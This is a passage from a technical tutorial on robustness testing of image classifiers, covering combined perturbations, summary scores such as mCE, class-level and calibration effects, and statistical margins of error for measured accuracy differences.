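| One change | 87.1% | 84.8% | 1.8% |
| Two changes | 87.4% | 85.4% | 1.4% |

After training on two changes, average accuracy on the worst set is 85.4%, based on the results for individual classifiers. The paper's text gives 89.57%, but that is the average for the best set.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a classifier's 69 accuracies, as a percentage of their mean. Dai and Berleant plot it on the horizontal axis and mean accuracy on the vertical axis, and call the result an mCV plot. The network trained on unaltered images is the reference point, which divides the plot into four quadrants. A classifier in the upper left quadrant is more accurate on average and steadier than the reference.

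Dai and Berleant conclude that training on paired changes makes classifiers more consistent. However, it raises their worst accuracy only slightly, and a more consistent classifier can still be less accurate. The most consistent of the 27 classifiers, a ResNet-50 trained on images with both kinds of noise, has a coefficient of only 0.12%. Its accuracy on its best set is 82.18%, lower than the 85.46% that the ResNet-50 trained on unaltered images gets on its worst.

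The accuracies may not be ordinary top-1 accuracies. With 500 test images, top-1 accuracy must be a multiple of 0.2%, but the paper lists values such as 92.08%. The accuracies listed for single sets are all multiples of 0.02%, which would fit either test sets of 5,000 images or a score that treats each image as ten yes-or-no decisions, one per class. On the ten-decision score, a classifier that picks classes at random gets 82%, because a wrong pick still leaves eight of the ten decisions correct. If the paper used that score, the steadiest ResNet-50 may be steady because it picks classes at random.

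The study's published results pool single and paired changes in testing, so they don't show whether the changes interact. To measure interaction, a tester has to report accuracy for each change alone and for the pair.

### Covering every pair with 25 sets

A tester who applies five perturbations one at a time, at five levels each, needs 5 × 5 = 25 augmented validation sets. A full grid of combinations needs 5⁵ = 3,125. On ImageNet's validation images, the first approach requires 1.25 million predictions and the second requires 156 million.

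A *pairwise design* also needs only 25 sets, yet it includes every pair of levels of any two perturbations exactly once. To build one, number the levels from 0 to 4 and make one set for each choice of i and j from 0 to 4:

| Perturbation | Level |
|---|---|
| Brightness | i |
| Blur | j |
| Noise | i + j |
| Rotation | i + 2j |
| Compression | i + 3j |

Any level above 4 is replaced by its remainder after division by 5, so i = 1 and j = 2 give the levels 1, 2, 3, 0 and 2. There are ten ways to choose two perturbations and 25 pairs of levels for each choice, which makes 250 pairs to cover. Each set contains ten of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 sets.

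If one pair of levels makes a classifier fail regardless of the other changes, at least one set will show a low score. That score won't identify the pair, because no set contains only two changes. If level 0 means no change, one set is unaltered, 20 sets have four changes and four have all five. The tester therefore has to follow up a low score by testing the suspected pairs alone. Four or five changes together may also fall outside the label-preserving range even if each change is within it, so the levels should be mild.

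The 25 sets can miss a failure that requires three particular levels together, because they include only 250 of the 1,250 three-way combinations. Pairwise testing comes from conventional software, where most faults depend on one or two settings. Assuming the same of image classifiers is less safe, since Mason and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling as they added changes.

Pairwise designs can still expose failures that single-change tests miss. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) tested three networks that output a steering angle from a road image. They started with seven kinds of change at ten settings each. For each of 19 photographs, they kept only the settings that, on their own, moved every network's output by no more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. They then combined these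 settings in a pairwise design. For one photograph, 29 of the 121 combined tests moved the output of the Autumn network by more than the limit, and 95 did so for the Chauffeur network. The third network, Rambo, passed every combined test on eight of the photographs. The order of the changes made little difference.

These failures don't prove that the changes interact. Each test could combine up to seven changes, and several deviations just under 0.1 can add up to more than the limit. The correct steering angle may also change when software rotates or shifts the road. But a tester who had tried each change separately would have passed all three networks.

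### Predicting combinations from pairs

Measuring every pair of changes on its own requires more test sets than a pairwise design but shows which pairs interact. With five perturbations, each either absent or at one of four levels, it takes 181 sets, of which 1 is unaltered, 20 have one change and 160 have two. *TestifAI*, the method of Arif and colleagues, measures every pair this way and then estimates accuracy for combinations of three or more changes without running them.

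Arif and colleagues criticise fixed benchmarks such as ImageNet-C for treating each perturbation as a single unit. Fog, for instance, combines several effects, but the user cannot vary them separately or see how fog interacts with motion blur. In *TestifAI*, the user chooses the perturbations and their levels. Software runs all the single and paired tests, then trains a random forest (a prediction method that combines many decision trees) on the results. The user can then ask for the average accuracy over a range of combinations, such as all those with strong zoom and mild blur.

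They checked this on four image tasks and one language task. Three perturbations at six levels each, including no change, give 216 tests. The forest learned from 91 of them and predicted the other 125. Over 90% of its estimates for all 216 tests were within 0.1 of the true accuracy, though this includes the 91 it had learned from. The region where all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher is a fairer check, because the forest had seen none of those combinations. The error in average accuracy there was at most 0.109. Combined with a rule that stops a test once its running results settle, the method needed 58% to 83% fewer predictions than a full grid.

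Arif and colleagues checked *TestifAI* by running full grids of combined changes, and the results show what single-change tests miss. As the number of changes grew, accuracies fell and became more spread out, so some combinations were much more harmful than others. TestifAI does not search for failing combinations, and its predictions were less reliable for handwritten digits and traffic signs than for the other tasks. It can also miss an effect that appears only when three changes coincide, so Arif and colleagues recommend running a few three-way tests where such effects seem likely.

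Another option is to test only combinations that occur in practice. *SpaceDG* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in vision-language models, has six such combinations. One imitates a photograph taken at night by combining low light, motion blur and low resolution, with one change at its usual strength and the others milder. *GlobalForge* (2026) includes a test for detectors of AI-generated images that applies one to five randomly chosen changes to each image. It allows repeats because a picture shared online may be compressed several times. Random chains give a good estimate of average accuracy over many combinations with little computation, but they make it harder to trace a failure to its cause.

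### Average or worst combination?

As with single changes, average accuracy over many combinations can be far higher than worst-case accuracy, which counts only the images that the classifier gets right under every combination. Accuracy on the worst set, which is the classifier's lowest score when every image gets the same combination, lies between the two.

Engstrom and colleagues measured average and worst-case accuracy on images that were both rotated and shifted. For the average, they gave each image one random combination of rotation and shift. For the worst case, they combined the 31 angles from their rotation test with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for 775 combinations per image.

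| | Unaltered | Random combination | Worst of 775 for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |

On MNIST, the network classified 89.80% of images correctly under the worst shift alone and 70.98% under the worst rotation alone, but only 26.02% when both were allowed. Part of this drop comes from having far more combinations to try, so a worst-case figure is hard to interpret without the number of combinations tried. A test that needs less computation, using ten random combinations per image, gave accuracies of 73.32% on MNIST and 47.83% on ImageNet. True worst-case accuracy can be no higher than these figures.

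Average accuracy is the right measure when each image arrives once, nobody chooses its condition, and all errors are about equally serious. The average should then weight each combination of conditions by how often it occurs. If the camera uses a slower shutter at night, drawing brightness and blur independently would make dark, blurred images too rare. Accuracy on the worst set is more useful for deciding when to switch the classifier off, because it identifies a condition in which the classifier gets many images wrong.

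The worst case for each image matters when someone can keep trying until the classifier fails, for example by tilting a forbidden picture until a filter accepts it. It also matters when a camera records the same object from many positions and a single error is dangerous, although some of the 775 combinations may never occur in the camera's images.

The choice of measure can change which training method looks worthwhile. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to ImageNet training, accuracy on random combinations of the two rose from 63.39% to 68.60%, but worst-case accuracy rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points. Training instead on the most damaging of ten random combinations for each image raised accuracy on random combinations to 73.19% and worst-case accuracy to 52.76%, with no loss on unaltered images.

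## What is lost when a sweep is reduced to one number?

Two classifiers can have the same robustness score and still fail under different conditions, just as they can with clean accuracy. The best-known score, mean corruption error (mCE), averages a classifier's errors over 15 kinds of image change at five levels each, relative to the errors of an older network. A different list of changes, different weights or a different reference network can change which classifier ranks first. The average also does not show losses confined to a few classes, or whether the classifier's confidence still matches its accuracy.

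### From 75 error rates to one score

ImageNet-C gives a tester 75 error rates for each model, one for every corruption at every severity level. To combine them, Hendrycks and Dietterich first compute a *corruption error* for each corruption c:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the shares of images that the tested model gets wrong under corruption c at levels 1 to 5, and R₁ to R₅ are the same shares for AlexNet, the reference model. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for difficulty, since fog usually obscures an object more than extra brightness does. The mCE is the mean of the 15 corruption errors, in per cent, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Lower scores are better.

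A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any images. *Relative* corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds. With E₀ and R₀ as the error rates on clean images, it is

relative CE(c) = (E₁ + … + E₅ − 5E₀) / (R₁ + … + R₅ − 5R₀)

and relative mCE is its mean over the 15 corruptions. Here is an invented example for one corruption:

| Error rate | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
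|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 20% | 24% | 30% | 38% | 50% | 68% | 210% |
| Reference | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350% |

The model makes 100 errors on clean images and 210 on corrupted ones, while the reference makes 200 and 350. The corruption error is 210 / 350 = 60%, so the model makes 60% as many errors as the reference on corrupted images. The relative corruption error counts only the errors that corruption adds, and it is higher, at (210 − 100) / (350 − 200) ≈ 73%.

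Clean error, mCE and relative mCE can rank real networks in three different orders, as these figures from Hendrycks and Dietterich show:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

Moving from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 raises clean error by 1.7 points but lowers mCE by 3.3 and relative mCE by 12.2. ResNet-50 is therefore the better choice for classifying only clean photographs, and DenseNet-121 is better for images as degraded as ImageNet-C's.

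Relative mCE is a poor guide to choosing a model. It ranks AlexNet ahead of ResNet-50, although AlexNet gets about 79% of the corrupted images wrong and ResNet-50 about 61%. AlexNet loses slightly fewer points of accuracy under corruption, partly because it is less accurate on clean images to begin with. The score is more useful for research, for example to test whether a new architecture resists corruption better or is just more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich used it to argue that mCE fell from AlexNet to ResNet mostly because general accuracy improved.

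### The choices inside the average

A single score depends on which perturbations it covers. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C include no rotation, shift or change of scale. In Maheshwari's sweep, ViT-B/16 beat ResNet-152 under strong noise but lost to it under rotation, so which model scores higher could depend on the perturbations chosen. Similar corruptions are also counted separately. Three of the 15 are kinds of noise, so a network whose corruption error falls by 30 points on each of them, and nowhere else, lowers its mCE by six points. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) trains networks on noise-like changes, and so reports the score both with and without the noise corruptions. Another check is to use a different list, such as the companion to ImageNet-C described by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey on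 the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*. Its ten corruptions look as different as possible from the original ones.

An average can also hide a gain behind a larger loss. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal program on the images before classification, ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. By their account, the program helped with noise but slightly blurred images with other corruptions. The higher mCE would mislead an engineer whose only problem is a noisy sensor.

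A single average gives every condition equal weight, so frost on the lens counts as much as JPEG compression, although compressed photographs are far more common. Equal weights are a guess about the conditions where the classifier will be used, though a reasonable one when nobody knows how often each will occur.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adds a second set of weights. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, so one extra percentage point of error raises the corruption error by 1.77 points for brightness and 1.08 for impulse noise. The imbalance is larger in relative mCE because brightness adds 13.0 points to AlexNet's clean error, while impulse noise adds 48.8. A point of error under brightness therefore counts almost four times as much as one under impulse noise.

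Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong, in which case the score is a plain average of the model's error rates. Any fixed baseline allows comparisons, but changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of two models. The next table uses invented error rates for two models and AlexNet's real error rates (56.5% for brightness and 88.6% for Gaussian noise).

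| | Brightness | Gaussian noise | Plain average | Average after dividing by AlexNet's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 30% | 80% | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Model Q | 40% | 68% | 54.0% | 73.8% |

Q is better on the plain average and P is better after the division.

Researchers also use the same names for different formulas. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* uses "mCE" for a plain average over 19 corruptions. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of microscope images of tissue, defines "relative corruption error" as average error on corrupted images divided by error on clean images. By that definition, a model whose error rises from 2% to 6% scores 3, and one whose error rises from 20% to 40% scores 2, so the far more accurate model looks worse. Even with the same formula, scores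 from two papers may not be comparable, because research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes. That paper reports plain average error beside mCE, so readers can see what the division changes.

**Mild and severe levels together.** Suppose a tester measures the accuracy of two classifiers at five levels of fog:

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
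|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 90% | 80% | 65% | 45% | 20% |
| Model B | 86% | 84% | 76% | 66% | 54% | 40% |

With equal weights on the five levels, B scores 64% and A scores 60%. Suppose weather records show that 50% of foggy hours are at level 1, 25% at level 2, 15% at level 3, 7% at level 4 and 3% at level 5. With these weights, A scores 78.5% and B scores 75.9%. Both weightings are defensible. Weighting by frequency gives the better estimate of how many foggy images each classifier will get right, but a tester may want thick fog to count for more than its frequency if errors in it are more dangerous.

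B's lead in the equally weighted comparison depends on level 5. Without it, both models average exactly 70%. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5, so B's lead could come entirely from images too damaged for a fair test.

### Other ways to summarise a sweep

Several other summaries are in common use. Applied to the fog example, they don't agree either.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, divided by its width | 67.2% | 68.6% |
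| Accuracy at a required level, here level 2 | 80% | 76% |
| Accuracy at the worst level | 20% | 40% |
| Share of clean accuracy retained, on average | 65% | 74% |

The area under the degradation curve includes the clean images and accounts for uneven gaps between deltas, but it depends on the units of the horizontal axis. Plotting noise by its variance instead of its standard deviation stretches the right-hand end of the curve, so strong noise counts for more. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the area on a scale of visual change.

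Accuracy at a required augmentation level is the easiest summary to interpret, and the best one if a specification names the level. It ignores accuracy at all other levels, so a model could pass at level 2 and lose most of its accuracy just beyond it.

The worst perturbation shows where a classifier most needs improvement. In *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023), a DenseNet-121 loses 36 points of accuracy on average over 19 corruptions at the highest severity. It loses 66 points under Gaussian blur and only 4 under brightness, so the average describes neither condition well. But the worst case depends heavily on the list, because adding one very harsh corruption can change every model's score. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Bench*, a comparison of 15 pretrained networks for medical images, use a compromise:

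robustness = 1 − (average loss + worst loss) / 2

Each loss is a share of the model's performance on clean images. A model that loses 10% on average and 40% under the worst perturbation scores 0.75. For chest X-rays, Lin and colleagues also average in the loss on images from another hospital.

The share of clean accuracy that a model retains on altered images favours models that had little accuracy to begin with. A classifier that gives every image the same class retains 100%. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) tested networks that outline camouflaged animals, scoring them by how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. A small network called RobustCODLite retained 92.3% of its clean score under corruption, compared with 87.7% for SINet-v2, but SINet-v2 had the higher score on corrupted images, 0.644 against 0.632. RobustCODLite had trained on the eight kinds of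 corruption used in the test, and without that training it retained only 86.5%.

Averaging scores makes little sense when test collections use different performance measures, so a tester can instead compare models by mean rank, ranking them on each collection and averaging the ranks. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, did this for four small networks, including their own vision transformer, ZACH-ViT. They trained each network on seven collections of medical images, with 50 images per class and five random seeds. They then applied noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and cutouts at three severities. They scored the models on the two collections with two classes by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. On the other five they used macro-F1, which combines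 missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over classes.

ZACH-ViT had the best mean rank on corrupted images, 1.57, ahead of a network called TransMIL at 2.00. Its lead depends partly on very small differences. On pneumonia X-rays, ZACH-ViT scored 0.775 and TransMIL 0.774. This gap of 0.001 counts as a full rank, the same as TransMIL's lead of 0.058 on images of colon tissue. If the two swapped places on the X-rays, their mean ranks would be 1.71 and 1.86. A plain average of the seven scores, though it mixes two measures, puts TransMIL narrowly ahead (0.472 to 0.468).

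Ranks also don't show how much the corruptions reduce performance. ZACH-ViT's mean rank was 1.57 on clean images too, but its score fell on all seven collections, for example from 0.304 to 0.255 on retinal scans. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero therefore also report the share of clean performance retained, which was highest for a network called ABMIL (0.96, against 0.92 for ZACH-ViT). On corrupted blood cell images, however, ABMIL scored only 0.214, while ZACH-ViT scored 0.559. They also plot scores against severity for each of the five kinds of corruption, so a reader can see whether a model's score falls steadily or suddenly. The plots are selected examples and omit most combinations of collection and corruption.

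### Losses in a few classes

All these summaries start from accuracy averaged over images, which can stay high even when the classifier does badly on a few classes. If accuracy falls by 20 points on 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and stays the same on the rest, overall accuracy falls by one point.

*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) describes a sweep in which six pretrained networks classified smaller and smaller crops of ImageNet images. Average accuracy held up until the crop contained less than about 30% of the picture, but for some classes 8% was enough, and for others accuracy began to fall at about 50%. Largely the same classes were fragile across the networks, so the cause is probably in the pictures and not in any one architecture.

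The weakest class can also change from one perturbation to another. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a ResNet-56 on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Cats are usually the hardest class in CIFAR-10, but dogs were the hardest under most of the corruptions. Under Gaussian noise, one class had very high accuracy because the network assigned many noisy images from other classes to it. A tester who looked only at that class's accuracy would mistake this bias for robustness. Counting how often the network predicts each class at each delta reveals the bias.

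Augmenting the training data can shift accuracy between classes in the same way. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on random crops and varied how small the crops could be. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Developers who choose the augmentation strength by average accuracy would select the setting that hurts these classes.

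Much of this damage comes from ImageNet's labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment and scored the networks with corrected labels, which allow several right answers per image. Accuracy on the 50 classes with the largest losses fell by an average of 5 points with the original labels, but by only 1 point with the corrected ones. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points dropped from 83 to 37. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for instance, and images of academic gowns often also show mortarboards, which have their own class. In such cases, stronger augmentation mostly changed which of two acceptable answers the network gave.

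Some of the losses are real. The supplement to *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* lists drops of 11 points for "tobacco shop" and 9 for "Siberian husky" even with the corrected labels. These experiments changed the training images, but labels are also worth checking after a stress test. If one class loses far more accuracy than the rest, a tester should look at the wrong answers before concluding that the model is the problem, because the labels may be the cause.

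### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Most classifiers attach a probability to each prediction, and many systems rely on it, for example by sending every image with a confidence below 80% to a person. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images for which its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and computes

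ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Suppose a model has a mean confidence of 90% on 60 images and gets 90% of them right, and has a mean confidence of 80% on another 40 but gets only half of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

Accuracy and calibration can worsen at different rates. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), the ECE of an ordinary ResNet-50 rises from 0.033 at ImageNet-C's level 1 to 0.098 at level 5, while the larger ResNet-200's rises only from 0.048 to 0.052. ResNet-50 is better calibrated than ResNet-200 on mildly altered images but much worse on severely altered ones. An average over the levels would hide this reversal, and mCE does not measure confidence.

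Lin and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.63) between the loss of AUC under perturbation and the rise in ECE. On photographs of skin lesions, two of their best networks still separated the classes well after perturbation, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. Such a rise would hardly affect a clinic that only ranked images by score, but it could lead to many more mistakes at one that acted on every score above a fixed threshold.

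A tester can also follow confidence along the sweep for a single image. Confidence should normally fall as the image gets worse. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* counts the swaps of neighbouring values needed to put the confidences in falling order. The sequence 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.60 needs one swap.

Some systems give a set of possible classes instead of one, and make the set large enough to contain the right class at a chosen rate. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tested such sets on ImageNet-C after tuning them on clean images. The sets contained the right class for 84.1% of images at brightness level 3, but for only 5.3% at contrast level 5. At contrast level 5, 75.7% of the sets were empty, which brought the average size down to 0.3 classes. A tester who looked only at size could mistake this for precision. A system can at least detect an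 empty set and ask for another photograph.

### When one score is enough

Despite these problems, testers often need a single score. Studying 15 curves for each of 40 models is impractical, and automated checks on every new version of a classifier need a rule for raising an alarm. Fixing the score in advance also prevents researchers from choosing whichever curve makes a new method look best. Hendrycks and Dietterich give preventing such cherry-picking as one reason for standardising the test.

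One score is enough to rank two models if one is at least as accurate as the other at every delta of every perturbation. Any weighted average of their accuracies will then rank them the same way. In the settings tabulated earlier from Maheshwari's sweep, ResNet-152 beats ResNet-50 in every row, so the choice of weights doesn't affect their ranking. If the accuracy curves cross, the tester can try several reasonable weightings and see whether the ranking changes.

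Lin and colleagues made such a check. Their overall score combines clean AUC, calibration, robustness and performance with few labelled training images. It reversed the order given by clean AUC in 21 of 105 pairs of networks, but the same three networks ranked highest under 1,000 random changes to the weights. This is good evidence for the leading group, though weaker than it sounds, because half of the changes altered only the weights of the four properties, which affect a quarter of the total score.

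They also show why a fixed reference is useful for tracking progress. When they rescaled the scores each time new networks joined the comparison, the scores of networks already in it changed by 0.05 on average and by up to 0.17. With a fixed reference group, those scores did not change. AlexNet is the fixed reference in mCE. It is a poor guide to how difficult each corruption is for current models, but it keeps scores from 2019 comparable with new ones.

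A weighted average is also the right basis for a decision if the tester knows how often each condition occurs and what an error in it costs. For conditions i with frequency pᵢ, cost per error cᵢ and accuracy Aᵢ, the expected cost per image is

sum over i of pᵢ × cᵢ × (1 − Aᵢ)

and the best model is the one with the lowest total. This doesn't work when some failures are unacceptable at any frequency, because good results elsewhere can outweigh them in the sum. In that case it is better to set a minimum accuracy for each condition and use the score only to choose among the models that pass. If a classifier must be at least 50% accurate at level 4 of fog, model A fails with 45%, even if most foggy hours are at level 1.

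## How much of a measured difference is chance?

A measured difference in accuracy depends partly on which images happen to be in the validation set and which training run produced the model. With 1,000 images, the choice of images alone can move an accuracy of 76% by about 2.6 points either way. Comparing each image with its altered copy gives a much more precise estimate of how much the alteration lowers accuracy. The training run matters more for altered images, where networks trained with the same recipe can score several points apart even if they score almost the same on clean images. A claim about one finished model therefore needs enough images, and a claim about a training method also needs several training runs.

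### The standard error of an accuracy

In the fog example, model A failed a minimum of 50% because its accuracy at level 4 was 45%. If the tester had used only 100 images, this would be weak evidence, because another 100 images of equally thick fog might have given 52%. The *standard error* is the typical size of such a chance error. For an accuracy p measured on n independently drawn images, it is

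SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for tests of language models, but it works for anything scored as right or wrong. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. In the fog example the margin is almost 10 points either way, so the true accuracy could well be above 50%.

For an accuracy of 76%, roughly that of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the margins are:

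| Images | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 8.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

A frozen classifier gives the same answers every time, so its accuracy on these images has no sampling error. The margin of error matters when someone uses the figure to predict accuracy on new images from the same source, altered in the same way. It does not account for wrong labels, a bug in the pipeline or a different camera.

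### Comparing each image with its altered copy

Suppose a classifier gets 780 of 1,000 images right. After darkening, 60 of those turn wrong and 30 others turn right:

| | Right after darkening | Wrong after darkening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls by 3 points, from 78% to 75%. If the two accuracies came from different images, the standard error of the drop would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The margin of error would then be 3.7 points, so the tester would conclude that the drop might be due to chance.

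But the images are the same. An unusually hard set of photographs lowers both accuracies, and most of this shared error cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. Only images that change between right and wrong add uncertainty. With l and g again as the shares that turn wrong and right, the paired standard error is

SE of the drop = √( (l + g − (l − g)²) / n )

With l = 0.06 and g = 0.03, the margin is only 1.9 points, so the drop is probably between about 1 and 5 points and very unlikely to be zero.

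The drop in accuracy is clear, but separate error bars on the two accuracies would hide it because they overlap, running from about 75.4% to 80.6% and from 72.3% to 77.7%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the related point that one error bar per model on a leaderboard is not generally enough to compare models, because the uncertainty of a difference depends on which two models are compared.

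*McNemar's test* applies the same idea. If darkening had no effect on accuracy overall, an image that changed would be as likely to turn right as to turn wrong, like a coin toss. With b images turning wrong and c turning right, the test computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Here the value is 30² / 90 = 10, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0016, the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work. The 910 images whose classification stayed right or stayed wrong do not affect the value. If 150 images had turned wrong and 120 right, the drop would still be 3 points, but the value would be 3.3, too low to rule out chance at the 5% level. When only a few images change, say fewer than 25, computing the coin-toss probability exactly is better.

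The same methods apply to two models tested on the same altered images, where b and c count the images that only one model gets right. In Maheshwari's noise sweep, ResNet-152 led ViT-B/16 by 0.4 points at level 0.1. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.6 points on 50,000 images. The paired margin is probably smaller, but it can't be calculated from the published accuracies, which is another reason to save every prediction.

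To test whether one model's accuracy drops more than another's, the tester should compute each model's drop on each image, subtract one from the other, and find the standard error of those differences. Testing each model's drop separately is not enough, because one could be statistically significant and the other not even if they are nearly equal, such as 2.0 and 1.8 points.

A tester can also estimate in advance how many images a test needs. For right-or-wrong predictions, Miller's formula for sample size becomes

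n ≈ 7.85 × (l + g − d²) / d²

where d = l − g is the drop to be detected. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% level. A 3-point drop in which 9% of images change takes about 780 images. A 1-point drop in which 5% change takes about 3,900.

### Ten altered copies are not ten new images

A sweep of ten brightness levels on 1,000 photographs yields 10,000 predictions, but it still contains only 1,000 photographs. A picture that is hard at one level is usually hard at the next. If each image has m copies, and the scores of any two copies have a correlation of r, the ordinary standard error of the average accuracy is too small by a factor of

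√( 1 + (m − 1)r )

In the darkening example, the correlation between an image's score before and after the change is about 0.75. With ten copies of each image and the same correlation between them, the margin of error is about 2.8 times as wide as it would be for the same number of separate images. An average accuracy of 75% over the sweep then has a margin of 2.4 points, compared with 0.8 for 10,000 separate images. A single altered set has a margin of 2.7 points, so the nine extra copies add very little precision.

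Miller found a similar effect in a mathematics test that has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62. In a reading test with many questions per passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. If every image has the same number of copies, one can account for the grouping by averaging the scores for each original image and computing the standard error from those averages.

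Random noise is another source of chance, because a different noise pattern might change the prediction. Testing each image with several patterns reduces this part of the error but not the part due to the choice of images. In an example from Miller, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two attempts per question then cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of attempts could cut it by more than two thirds.

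Some results have no simple formula for their standard error, such as an mCE or the delta at which accuracy falls below a floor. Here the tester can use a *bootstrap*, which imitates the drawing of new validation sets:

1. Draw 1,000 original images at random from the 1,000 available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each image drawn, take the saved predictions for all its copies, at every delta and from every model.
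3. Recompute the result.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

All copies of an image must stay together in step 2. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related items for the same reason. The original images can also form groups. If a validation set has several X-rays of each patient, or many frames of one video, the tester should draw patients or videos instead of single images.

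### Dozens of conditions and false alarms

Suppose two models are equally accurate under all 75 conditions in ImageNet-C, and a tester compares them under each condition at the 5% significance level. On average, 3.75 of the comparisons will look significant by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 98%. Because the 75 sets share the same photographs, that probability is lower in practice, but the expected number of false alarms is still 3.75.

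Two standard corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Under Holm's method, the smallest of 75 must be below 0.05/75, or about 0.0007, the next below 0.05/74, and so on until one fails. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/75, finds the largest k that passes, and accepts that result and all those before it. This method is less strict and is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the accepted results on average.

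The darkening result's p-value of 0.0016 would fail Holm's method even if it were the smallest of the 75 p-values. Under Benjamini-Hochberg it would pass if it were the third smallest, where the limit is 0.002. Holm's method is better for an acceptance test in which even one false alarm is a serious problem, and Benjamini-Hochberg is better for a search for weaknesses that someone will investigate further.

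The correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the tester ran, including those left out of the final report. *evalci* therefore corrects across all pairs of models. With several models, it can help to test first whether any of them differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that answered the same questions. With only two models, it gives the same result as a paired comparison.

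The lowest accuracy in a large sweep is partly due to bad luck, so it will probably be a little higher on fresh images.

### Fifty networks from one recipe

So far the model has been fixed, but retraining it with another random seed produces a different network. To measure how much this matters under stress, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their seed, and tested each on clean images and on ImageNet-C at level 5.

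They also tested BiT, a much larger network that its developers had pretrained on about 300 million images. They trained it further on ImageNet in 30 separate runs, varying the seed and how they set the new layer's initial values. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
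| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
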